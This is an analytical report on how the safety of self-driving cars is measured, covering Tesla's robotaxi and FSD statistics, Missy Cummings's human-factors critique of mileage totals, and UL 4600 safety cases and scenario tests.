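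Tesla's driverless service in Austin began in January 2026 with a handful of cars. According to the website Understanding Robots, about 25 cars in Texas were driverless by April, while others still had a monitor in the passenger seat. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that by early September most of the service outside the San Francisco Bay Area ran without monitors, in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. California still required a person in each car. In September, Tesla also launched the Cybercab, a two-door robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin.

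Tesla announced its mileage in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | Driverless |
| 3 September | 1 million | Driverless |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Driverless, with a breakdown by city |
| 24 November | 6 million | Driverless |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous", with no breakdown |

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, presented the July figure on an earnings call as 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Live in the Future (2026) calculated that an average human driver would have had about a 35% chance of the same result. Basenor puts the service's total paid miles at 2.4 million by the middle of the year, so roughly five in six of those miles were driven with a monitor in the car.

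According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla did not say whether December's figure of 10 million miles included supervised driving or tests from before paid rides began. It probably included one or the other. Tesla's driverless counter showed about 3.6 million miles on 25 October and 6 million on 24 November, an average of roughly 80,000 miles a day. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the cars would have had to drive about 500,000 miles a day. At close to the earlier pace, the driverless total on 2 December would have been closer to 7 million.

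These driverless miles come from a much narrower range of conditions than the customer miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reproduces Tesla's breakdown of the October total, in which Austin accounts for 68% and Texas as a whole for 95%. About 28% of the miles were at night, and 3.6% were in rain. None came from a city with a regular snow season. Tesla's published ODD includes freeways, but Tesla restricts the commercial rides to geofenced, low-speed streets and parking lots, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

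So Tesla, too, has been expanding one area at a time. That is sensible for a new service, and California's rules explain part of it. But the claim that Tesla needs less local proof has not been tested much, because the company has not yet taken the monitors out of cars in the varied conditions where its customers drive.

### What Tesla publishes and what it withholds

Tesla's Robotaxi Safety Report, which covers the 3.1 million driverless miles to 18 October, lists no one injured by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist. If both figures follow the same counting rules, the gap between zero and 9.1 is unlikely to be luck. Human drivers would usually strike no pedestrians or cyclists over that distance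 either.

Tesla Mag notes that Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Waymo's count has no such restriction. Tesla therefore leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and an occupant of the striking vehicle went to hospital. Excluding that crash is fair if the aim is to assign responsibility, but the restriction means that Tesla's count of zero injuries is not comparable with Waymo's injury rate. Tesla does include crashes that occurred while a remote operator was helping or controlling the car.

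The crash reports that Tesla files under the SGO include crashes that a count of injuries and airbag deployments would miss. AutoGuide counted 43 robotaxi reports in the autumn data, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Four of the reports involved Cybercabs, all in Austin. In two of them, another driver hit the Cybercab. In the others, one Cybercab drove into a large water-filled pothole, and another, with a passenger aboard, went over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and off a kerb. Neither of these two crashes hurt anyone, but both were driving errors.

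Tesla reported four more Cybercab crashes in the separate database for Level 2 systems. The Cybercabs were test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and one hit a passenger car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of the four crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted the narratives of all four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell what the software did or who was at fault.

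Tesla used to redact more. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was leaving narrative details out of its robotaxi crash reports too. The senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote in June that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted such details. Tesla's later descriptions of driverless crashes are an improvement, but they don't cover FSD, which supplies nearly all of its miles.

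The mileage data is also incomplete. The SGO doesn't require companies to report mileage, and the Robotaxi Safety Report leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor. The 43 crash reports include monitored cars, so dividing them by the Robotaxi Safety Report's mileage would give a meaningless rate. James adds that Tesla has not released detailed disengagement data, which records when control passed from the system to a person.

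Critics have had to rely on estimates. Fortune (2026) repeated Electrek's figure of one crash per 57,000 miles for the mostly monitored fleet up to February, which is nearly four times the crash rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Tesla because it includes trivial bumps, such as one at 1 mph with a pole or tree. Raw crash counts are unfair to Waymo for the same reason.

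NHTSA opened two inquiries in 2026 that bear on Tesla's claims. One is a special investigation of a crash in Texas. *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The other inquiry, opened on 4 September, examines whether Tesla correctly certified that the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards. *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026) notes that such an audit is not a finding of a defect. *Robotaxi Tesla* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) also mentions an NHTSA review of reports that robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, without any collision, but this needs confirmation from a better source.

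### Testing the comparison with human drivers

In November 2025 Tesla claimed that North American owners using FSD drove about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Its executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. The comparison with the US average favours Tesla in several ways.

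#### Where and when people use FSD

In 2025, 63% of FSD miles on Tesla's current hardware in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of miles in human-driven Teslas with modern safety features. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, so this difference alone can make FSD look safer. If every car had 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads (invented figures), FSD would average 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.06 crashes per million miles, and the human-driven cars would average 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 2 = 1.31. FSD's overall rate would be about a fifth lower even though it was no safer on either kind of road.

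Tesla compares collision rates within each type of road, which removes most of the distortion from highway miles. It reports that cars using FSD have 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collectors and 40% fewer on local streets than its own human-driven cars with modern safety features. The advantage is smallest on local streets, which are important for a robotaxi but account for only 4% of FSD miles.

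Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the route. Owners choose when to switch FSD on. If they tend to drive manually through downpours or confusing junctions, those harder miles count as manual rather than FSD miles, which improves the FSD rate and worsens the manual one. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations, not estimates of cause.

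#### The age of the cars

The average car on North American roads is 12.6 years old, by Tesla's figure, and many cars of that age have no automatic emergency braking. Tesla's own data show how much this can matter. On arterial roads, FSD's rate of major collisions was 10% of the rate for older human-driven Teslas without active safety features, but 31% of the rate for human-driven Teslas that have them. These figures imply that, with people driving both, the Teslas with active safety features had major collisions about a third as often as the older ones. On local streets, they had them about half as often. None of that difference is due to FSD, though some of it may come from who owns the cars.

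Tesla replies that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct one and that the US average only reinforces it. This answers the objection about age well, but it means giving up the largest multiples. A reduction of 40% to 69% makes FSD roughly two to three times safer, rather than ten times safer, than a person driving a similar Tesla.

#### What counts as a crash

The senators, relying largely on a Reuters investigation, object that Tesla counts airbag deployments in its own cars but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many tow-away crashes set off no airbag, so the human rate comes out too high. There is a federal category for airbag crashes, but Tesla says it used the towing data because, among the federal sampling systems it considered, they came closest in severity to the collisions it tracks. It also notes that the federal data miss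 unreported crashes, which makes human drivers look safer.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before, while the SGO uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a car heading toward a hazard and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's method leaves that crash out of the FSD count. Such cases may be uncommon, because most emergencies unfold faster than that, but only Tesla has the data to count them.

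Tesla's crash data also depend on the car being able to send them, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that does this. Data from human-driven Teslas should be lost in much the same way, so the missing data distort the comparison within the fleet less than the comparison with the US average, which comes from police records.

#### The person who takes over

Better data on roads, cars and crash definitions would still leave the main difficulty. Let a be the number of crashes per million miles that the system would have with nobody watching, and c the share of them that the driver prevents. Leaving aside crashes that the driver causes, the supervised rate is

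R = a(1 − c).

Tesla's figure of one major collision in 5 million supervised miles is a rate of 0.2 per million. This rate doesn't show how often the system would crash without a driver, because it also depends on how many crashes drivers prevent. A system that would crash 2 times per million miles on its own would have a supervised rate of 0.2 if drivers prevented 90% of those crashes. A system that would crash 20 times would have the same rate if drivers prevented 99%.

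More supervised miles measure R more precisely, but they can't separate a from c. Tesla also reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving. This suggests fewer close calls, but a driver who takes over early enough prevents the emergency braking as well as the crash.

In its European submission, Tesla attributes FSD's low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over and to the camera system that keeps them attentive, and it describes FSD as designed to "augment, rather than replace, human oversight". That is a reasonable defence of a Level 2 product, and the data support a claim that an owner with FSD crashes less than an owner without it. To support a safety claim about a car with no one in the driver's seat, Tesla would need to publish how often drivers take over, in what conditions, and what a reconstruction suggests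 would have happened if they hadn't.

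## Missy Cummings and the human-factors case against counting miles

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines around the limits of human attention and reaction time. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, has applied it to self-driving cars for more than a decade. In a 2025 Land Line interview, *Data on autonomous vehicles reveals serious concerns*, she recalls that the advanced automation of the 1990s already caused mode confusion, in which a pilot loses track of what the automation is doing. In late 2021 she joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser, where she studied the crash reports that companies file under the SGO.

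Cummings has two main objections to mileage totals. Most miles are easy, so they rarely test the judgment a car needs in a new situation. People also help the cars, so the record doesn't reflect the software's performance alone.

### Her answer to Google's two million miles

In March 2016 Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had advertised two million miles without an accident. In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) applauded this but pointed out that New York's taxis drive that far in a day and a half. She complained that in robotics "demonstrations are substituted for rigorous testing".

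She also cited a RAND Corporation estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Cummings said it wasn't good enough to let the cars accumulate miles in California or southern Texas. She wanted NHTSA to lead a programme of tests on "corner cases", the extreme conditions in which cars will have to operate.

Her examples included standing water, sudden downpours, snow, a police officer directing traffic by hand, and streets where the map is out of date. Others involved people interfering on purpose. A hacker can fake the GPS signal, a $60 laser device can make a car detect objects that aren't there, and pedestrians or other drivers may provoke a car to see what it does. Testers can stage these cases, which may seldom come up in everyday driving.

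Cummings also opposed certifying self-driving cars until manufacturers disclosed how they tested them and released the data for outside experts to check. She noted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would never let airliners land automatically without test evidence it could verify. She supported California's rule at the time, which required a human in the driver's seat.

Cummings's taxi comparison is much weaker now. By her figure, New York's taxis drove about 9 million miles a week, and by July 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million a week with nobody at the wheel. Her point about corner cases holds up better, because even Waymo's much larger total includes little driving in snow.

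### Why learned perception is brittle

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) gives a technical reason for distrusting easy miles, which is that algorithms can be brittle, meaning they can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

A vision system learns to recognise an object from tens of thousands of labelled pictures. In Cummings's simplified account, it breaks each picture into edges, the transitions between light and dark, and learns which arrangements of edges match each label. Once the system labels something as an animal in the road, the car can apply a rule, such as stopping. If snow covers part of a lane line or a branch hangs across a sign, the edges may no longer match anything the system has learned. Researchers have caused such errors deliberately. One group put four black and white stickers on a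 stop sign and made an algorithm read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another showed that changing a single pixel could make an algorithm mislabel an object.

Cummings told Carnegie Council (2021) that a thermostat error is a small problem because someone can turn the thermostat up or down. If a car misclassifies a pedestrian ahead as something else, the error can be fatal.

People also build up a picture of the road from what their senses detect, which psychologists call bottom-up reasoning. But they add top-down reasoning, in which experience and expectation fill the gaps. A driver who can see half a lane line under the snow infers where the rest of it runs. Cummings argues that machine learning has only the bottom-up half. To show where this matters, she extends a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen into four levels, from least to most uncertain:

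| Level | Driving example |
|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping the car between clear lane lines |
| Rule | Recognising a stop sign and stopping at it |
| Knowledge | Working out that a sign half hidden by leaves is a stop sign |
| Expertise | Deciding what to do where several traffic signs conflict |

Most driving needs only skills and rules, which are what computers do best. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles and rarely need the other two levels.

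A 2017 crash in Las Vegas illustrates her point. A truck driver backed up very slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind, a driverless shuttle, to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and couldn't drive in reverse, so the two collided.

Engineers usually respond to a failure like this by collecting more examples and retraining the software, and Tesla gives this as a reason for having a large fleet. Cummings doubts that engineers can ever collect enough examples, because each new sensor or condition requires more data.

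But her 2021 paper claims too much. It describes a sign partly covered by vegetation as "impossible to interpret" for a vision algorithm. Waymo's cars have since driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, on streets that surely have some overgrown signs. They would be very unlikely to have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark if they regularly failed to read such signs. The paper also concludes that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Whether Waymo's service meets that condition depends on how much its remote staff contribute.

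Top-down reasoning can also fail. Cummings illustrates top-down reasoning with the Kanizsa triangle, an arrangement of notched circles and V shapes in which most people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Expectation can mislead a driver in the same way.

Still, a low crash rate doesn't prove that the cars can interpret strange scenes. A robotaxi that can't interpret what is in front of it may stop and wait for advice, which usually causes no crash. Waymo's crash rate shows that such failures seldom lead to a collision, which is valuable, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

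Developers now try to simulate the driving experience their cars lack. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, Waymo uses a "world model", which generates realistic simulated scenes, to rehearse events as rare as tornados and wandering elephants. Cummings says that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies aren't doing enough testing.

### Demonstrations and readiness

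Cummings would judge maturity by the technology readiness levels that NASA introduced in the 1970s. The scale now runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. A prototype reaches level 6 when it works in a *relevant* environment and level 7 when it works in a *realistic* one. The US government's audit office adds that a level 7 prototype should be in its final form.

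In 2021 Cummings put driverless cars at level 6. She wrote that companies had given impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California, but that the cars still couldn't drive reliably in rain, snow or low sun, and often failed where lane paint had faded. On this view, another ten million miles in Phoenix would leave a car at level 6, because it wouldn't be driving in any new conditions.

She adds a warning from aviation. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for more than fifty years, so people assumed that the control software in the new 737 MAX didn't need to be treated as a new component. The software was quite different from that of the older aircraft, and Cummings puts it at level 5 or 6. She argues that the whole aircraft was only as mature as its least mature part. A long driving record can create the same false confidence after a major software change. The same can happen after a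 change of lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, because engineers then have to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensors' data.

This is a good reason to ask which version of a car drove which miles. Cummings's use of weather is less convincing, because it holds a robotaxi to conditions outside its ODD. She says cars must work in all weather to reach a broad market, but that is a commercial requirement. A Level 4 car doesn't have to drive in snow to be safe, if it recognises snow and stops. In her conclusion, she asks only that a system can work in its "intended operational domains". Waymo's service in Phoenix, with 92.1 million driverless miles, is well past the demonstration stage by that standard.

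### The comparison with Uber and Lyft drivers

Cummings and Ben Bauchwitz, who works at Charles River Analytics, tested the companies' safety claims against crash data in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* in late 2024. They matched crash reports from NHTSA and California's motor vehicle department with records from the state commission that oversees commercial robotaxis, NHTSA's database of fatal crashes and federal estimates of miles driven. Cummings discussed the study in *Missy Cummings*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast interview from early 2025.

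It compared self-driving cars with average drivers and with Uber and Lyft drivers. Cummings agreed when the podcast's host said that Waymo's cars and those rideshare drivers crash six times as often as normal drivers. She told Land Line that Waymo's cars were "more on par with rideshare drivers", who crash four to six times as often as average. She suspects that rideshare drivers crash so often because they have to watch their phones for new rides.

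In the largest group of self-driving crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Cummings blames phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the driver behind can't stop in time. She told Land Line that in any given month, Waymo had almost twice as many rear-end collisions as an average driver. In her June 2025 keynote, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) lists these crashes under perception. She lists crashes that followed unexpected actions by others as planning problems.

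#### The age of the data

The keynote used California crash data from 2022 and 2023, when driverless service was still small. By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Kusano (2023), a paper by Waymo's researchers. That is less than 3% of their total as of June 2026, so findings from that period can't show how the current fleet performs.

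Age doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though. The Waymo paper put injury crashes over those same miles at 80% below the human rate. Cummings and Waymo's researchers reached opposite conclusions about overlapping periods. The Waymo paper came out first, so it isn't a reply to Cummings and Bauchwitz.

#### How the count changes the answer

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for safety claims, and it quotes Waymo's statement that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate compares very differently with the human rate depending on which crashes are counted. Its rate is about four times the national rate of police-reported crashes when all its driverless crashes are included, however small, but 68% below the human rate in the same areas when only crashes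 that an ordinary driver would have reported are included.

Counting every scrape on one side and only police-reported crashes on the other could therefore produce most of the multiple Cummings gives. If she and Bauchwitz counted that way, their result is weak evidence about injuries. The rear-end finding has the same problem. IIHS researchers found no such excess, and Waymo reports fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than its benchmark predicts. That reduction is much smaller than the one at intersections, though, which gives her concern some support.

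Cummings told Land Line that it isn't fair to compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, because Waymo has remote operators. If she is right, the objection applies to her multiple as well as to Waymo's reductions. The comparison is still useful to a pedestrian, who cares whether the whole service is safe, not which part of it prevented the crash.

In the podcast, she also said that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles before anyone could properly compare it with human drivers, and that she expected this to take years. Waymo had passed that total by the end of June 2026, about a year and a half later. No single threshold suits every kind of crash, because deaths are much rarer than injuries and comparing death rates takes far more miles. Cummings also needed to explain why, if there were too few miles to show that Waymo was safer, there were enough to show that it wasn't.

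#### The charge of bias

When news of Cummings's NHTSA appointment broke in October 2021, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that her record was biased against Tesla. She later wrote that she had received threats to her physical safety for speaking about the dangers of AI in vehicles. She also has financial ties to the subject. In the podcast, she disclosed occasional paid work for the state of California. She also mentioned legal work in Uber and Lyft cases and helping Tesla drivers who face prosecution.

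Those ties are a reason to check her methods, just as working for Waymo is a reason to check its researchers' methods. But the ties don't show whether her crash multiple is right, so the way she counted crashes matters more.

### People as part of the system

In a 2014 article that Cummings attached to her Senate testimony, she and Jason Ryan argue that automation and human attention can fail together. Automation leaves people bored, bored people get distracted, and distracted people may not know what the machine is doing when they have to intervene. Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to react, and at 65 mph a car travels about 48 feet in that time.

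The article's examples come from aviation. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice they had accidentally disengaged the autopilot. No alarm alerted them, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. Cummings and Ryan would classify such accidents as failures of the interaction between people and automation, though official reports often blame human error. They also acknowledge that automation has been key to making flying safer. The accident rate for commercial jets fell from about 4 per million departures in the mid-1970s to 1.4.

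Better software can therefore make a fleet's supervised crash record worse. In the earlier formula for the supervised crash rate, R = a(1 − c), a is the rate at which the system would crash alone and c is the share of those crashes that the driver prevents. In an invented example, a is 20 per million miles and drivers prevent 99% of the crashes, so R is 0.2. An update then halves a to 10, but drivers come to trust the car, look away more often and prevent only 96%, so R doubles to 0.4. A company can also improve its record without changing the software, by making drivers pay closer attention.

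#### The Swiss cheese model

Safety researchers often use the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. In *Are We There Yet?*, a set of slides on the hazards of self-driving, Cummings treats the safety of automated vehicles as a property of the whole system and calls her version of the model the "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model". The slides also refer to the "babysitting" that automated vehicles need.

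*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which Cummings wrote for IEEE Spectrum after her time at NHTSA, describes weaknesses that fit such layers: coding errors, too little testing, outdated models, poor responses when a car gets stuck, and regulators without enough technical staff. She argues that removing the driver moves human error to the people who write the software, and that their errors can stay hidden until a situation exposes them.

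One of her cases shows how several weaknesses can combine to cause a crash. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that its software had predicted the position of the back of the bus using the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected the lidar data. Evidently no earlier test had exposed this combination of faults. A better prediction, more weight on the lidar data or a test with an articulated bus might each have prevented the crash.

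Cummings warns that a fleet can have similar problems when it moves to a city with different buses. Miles driven in the first city wouldn't reveal the problems, and engineers would have to update the model before the cars arrived.

The Swiss cheese model is useful for explaining a crash afterwards and for deciding where to look for the next one, but it can't be used to estimate how often the holes will line up. That requires counting crashes over miles driven, so Cummings's system view needs the kind of evidence she criticises.

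Cummings also includes remote staff in the system. Waymo responds that the staff offer guidance only when a car requests it, and that the car can reject guidance it rates as unsafe.

### The tests she would require

In the Center for Auto Safety interview, Cummings proposes a two-stage vision test that a car would have to pass before a company could sell or deploy it. In the first stage, an examiner shows the software a series of still images, which it has to classify correctly with high probability. If it passes, the second stage tests how well the car detects moving objects. She models the test on the FAA's approval of aircraft types. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually steps in only after something has gone wrong.

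Tests with still images are cheap and repeatable, and every company could be given the same ones. Keeping the images hidden would also stop developers from training on the answers. But the first stage would miss some of the failures that worry her most. Cruise's lidar detected the bus correctly, but the software mishandled the data. A test of photographs wouldn't have caught that, and the second stage would have caught it only if an examiner had thought to include an articulated bus. Her own account of brittleness suggests that no finite set of test scenes can cover everything, so a vision test could identify cars that aren't ready without proving that the rest are.

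Besides vision tests, Cummings expects certification to combine testing with statistical models, and she supports tests of new software before companies send it to their fleets. She also wants standards for remote operations, drawing on more than thirty years of military experience with drones. These would require an emergency stop, which she considers standard for robots. In the interview she described a passenger trapped in a Waymo car that kept circling a parking lot while the remote operator said they couldn't stop it. An emergency stop would help in that situation, but it would help less in a crash that unfolds in a second or two, because the command has to travel over the mobile networks whose delays she criticises.

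Cummings suggests that cities put cameras at the worst junctions and that states fine a company $5,000 each time one of its cars comes close to hitting someone in a crosswalk. This would work without federal action and produce a record of near misses, which crash data don't include.

All of these remedies need officials who understand the software. Cummings has said since her Senate testimony that the government lacks such officials, and she still thought so after working at NHTSA. Even so, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum that calling for a ban or even a pause on AI in vehicles would be irresponsible, because the technology has clear advantages.

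### Her view since the driverless record grew

In the 2025 Land Line interview, Cummings rejected Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers but credited the company with showing how to run such a service, "particularly at suburban speeds". She doubted that its approach would extend to highways, where a car has less time to recognise an object and a false alarm can cause a much worse crash. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of construction sites, which supports her caution but doesn't show that the cars had the perception problem she described.

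In August 2026, Washington, D.C., was about to consider a bill to allow driverless taxis. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Cummings said "things will probably go okay" as long as there was no bad weather, no motorcade and no strange event filling the street with pedestrians. Otherwise she expected traffic jams unlike any the city had seen. She also raised a security question, because staff abroad might view live footage of the capital. Waymo has remote workers in the Philippines as well as in Arizona and Michigan.

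This is a milder judgment of ordinary driving than the one she gave in 2025, but she did not say that Waymo's newer crash data had changed her mind. She still argues, as she did in 2016, that the cars do well in normal conditions and have trouble when conditions are abnormal. The newer data don't refute that argument, because a frozen robotaxi can block a motorcade without hitting anything. But they are strong evidence against her claim that Waymo's cars crash about as often as rideshare drivers.

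Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, agreed that Washington differs from the company's other cities in its many motorcades and its street plan. He said Waymo had driven more than 300,000 miles there over almost two years with a trained person behind the wheel. That total doesn't show how many motorcades, protests and sudden road closures the cars met, or how often the person had to take over. Waymo could answer much of Cummings's objection by publishing those counts.

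## Readiness as a safety case, and what the rules require

Cummings wants every car to pass a test before a company deploys it. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist who criticised aggregate dashboards, asks for more than a test. Like many safety engineers, he treats readiness as a claim about one system in one stated ODD, and he expects the developer to support it with a written argument. Miles are one item of evidence in that argument, along with test results, analyses of what could fail and records of how the company works.

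Koopman is the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. He told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that the government should require companies to follow their own industry's standards, as aviation does. Otherwise, he argued, companies under pressure to launch have a strong incentive to cut corners and bet on getting lucky.

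### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Like Waymo, every developer has to judge a system safe before it has any driverless miles. Koopman and Wagner (2020) call this a cyclic dependency in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Both worked for Edge Case Research, which helped produce UL 4600, so they had a stake in the remedy they proposed.

Each of the usual shortcuts for showing that a self-driving car is ready has a weakness. A driving test works for people because an examiner can assume a certain maturity in anyone old enough to take it, but the examiner can't assume that of software. Test miles can mislead if the software changes partway through or if the cars avoid the riskier parts of their operational design domain. A catalogue of scenarios includes only hazards that people have already found.

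Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that records 100 million miles of road data, uses them to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the simulation with 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose that 50 hazards each occur once in 100 million miles on average (an invented figure). Each has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, so about 18 would be missing. After launch, the cars would meet one of those 18 about once every 5.4 million miles. The 10 billion simulated miles wouldn't help much, because they come from recordings that lack these hazards.

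Koopman and Wagner therefore accept that a company will launch with some uncertainty. Under what they call a positive trust balance, a company may launch if it has good reason to expect acceptable safety, based on sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable. It must then watch its fleet closely and correct the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. It also needs a safety culture in which nobody excuses weak preparation by promising a later update.

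This is realistic, but other people on the road bear the remaining risk while the company collects feedback, and outsiders can't easily check a safety culture. In his testimony, Koopman asked for independent assessment and for mandatory reports of crashes, hard braking and lanes blocked for more than 60 seconds, along with the miles driven. He also told the subcommittee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer. That was fair in July 2023, but the IIHS study has since provided some such data for Waymo.

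### The parts of a safety case

UL 4600 first appeared in 2020, and its third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Under the standard, a safety case is a written argument that starts with a main claim. Engineers divide that claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence is good enough.

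The standard contains long lists of topics that the company must consider, including unusual features of the ODD, but it doesn't prescribe a design process. According to the scope text that GlobalSpec reproduces, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and design teams are expected to add topics of their own.

UL 4600 also leaves the meaning of "safe" largely to the company. Under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this gives the writers of the case a good deal of latitude. One company might aim to match the average driver and another might aim to match a sober, attentive one, and both could follow the standard. Anyone who reviews a safety case should check the definition of "safe" before the evidence.

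A safety case can also become false after launch, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the argument still holds. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers have many examples of these indicators but often don't state how each one contributes to safety. They propose a second set of indicators to monitor whether the first set works as expected.

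### A small safety case

Take the imaginary robotaxi company again, with its mapped zone in a dry city and its limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour. Its main claim is that the car is acceptably safe without a human driver inside that ODD. A few of the sub-claims might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects rain of 2.5 mm an hour or more and reaches a minimal risk condition | Track tests under sprinklers; supervised miles checked against rain gauges | A trip on which the car kept driving in heavier rain |
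| In light rain, at up to 40 km/h, the car avoids a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, wherever braking could prevent the collision | Track tests with dummies; simulation; supervised miles | A collision that the tests had ruled out, or too many near misses |
| After touching a person, the car stays still until staff confirm that nobody is underneath | Track tests with a dummy beside and under the car | One car that moves off |
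| The service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets | Simulation and supervised miles at first; driverless miles after launch | An injury rate clearly above the human benchmark |

Miles help support three of the four sub-claims. Only miles driven in rain count toward the first, and mileage provides almost no evidence for the third, because the car will rarely touch anyone. A single car moving off with a person underneath would disprove the third sub-claim, even if the injury rate stayed far below the human benchmark. The company would then have to withdraw its main claim until it had fixed the fault.

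An indicator can defeat a sub-claim before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a company's safety case is based on its fleet having at most one near miss with a pedestrian per 10,000 miles, and the fleet has nine in its first 20,000 miles. At the assumed rate, the company would expect two, and would see nine or more by chance in only about one of every 4,000 stretches of that length. It should stop relying on the assumption, even though its cars have not crashed.

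The limits in the ODD also need reasons. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to derive them for a car that parks itself. They start from the requirement that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They then trace the events that could lead to such a collision, such as detecting the person too late, and the conditions that make those events more likely, including rain, fog, poor light and high speed. Finally, they give each condition a scale with units. Light rain, for example, is anything below 0.25 cm an hour, the imaginary company's limit.

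They also use simulation results to adjust the limits automatically, but two of their published rules conflict. In certain lighting, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts some speeds above 57 km/h inside it. An engineer would have to resolve this conflict before using either rule in a safety case.

### Scenario tests and the Michigan assessment

Scenario tests are meant to cover situations that seldom arise in ordinary driving. The tester defines a situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and repeats it with different speeds and distances. Researchers at the University of Michigan have designed a two-stage programme of such tests that an outside body could run without access to a car's software (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

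#### The competency test

The first stage resembles a driving-licence test. Two numbers define each cut-in case: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The researchers used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to find out which combinations occur. They ranked the cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with how hard people brake in cut-ins. They left out trivial cases and those where a collision was unavoidable, and sampled the riskiest of the rest most densely. The car attempts each case three times and fails the competency if it collides even once.

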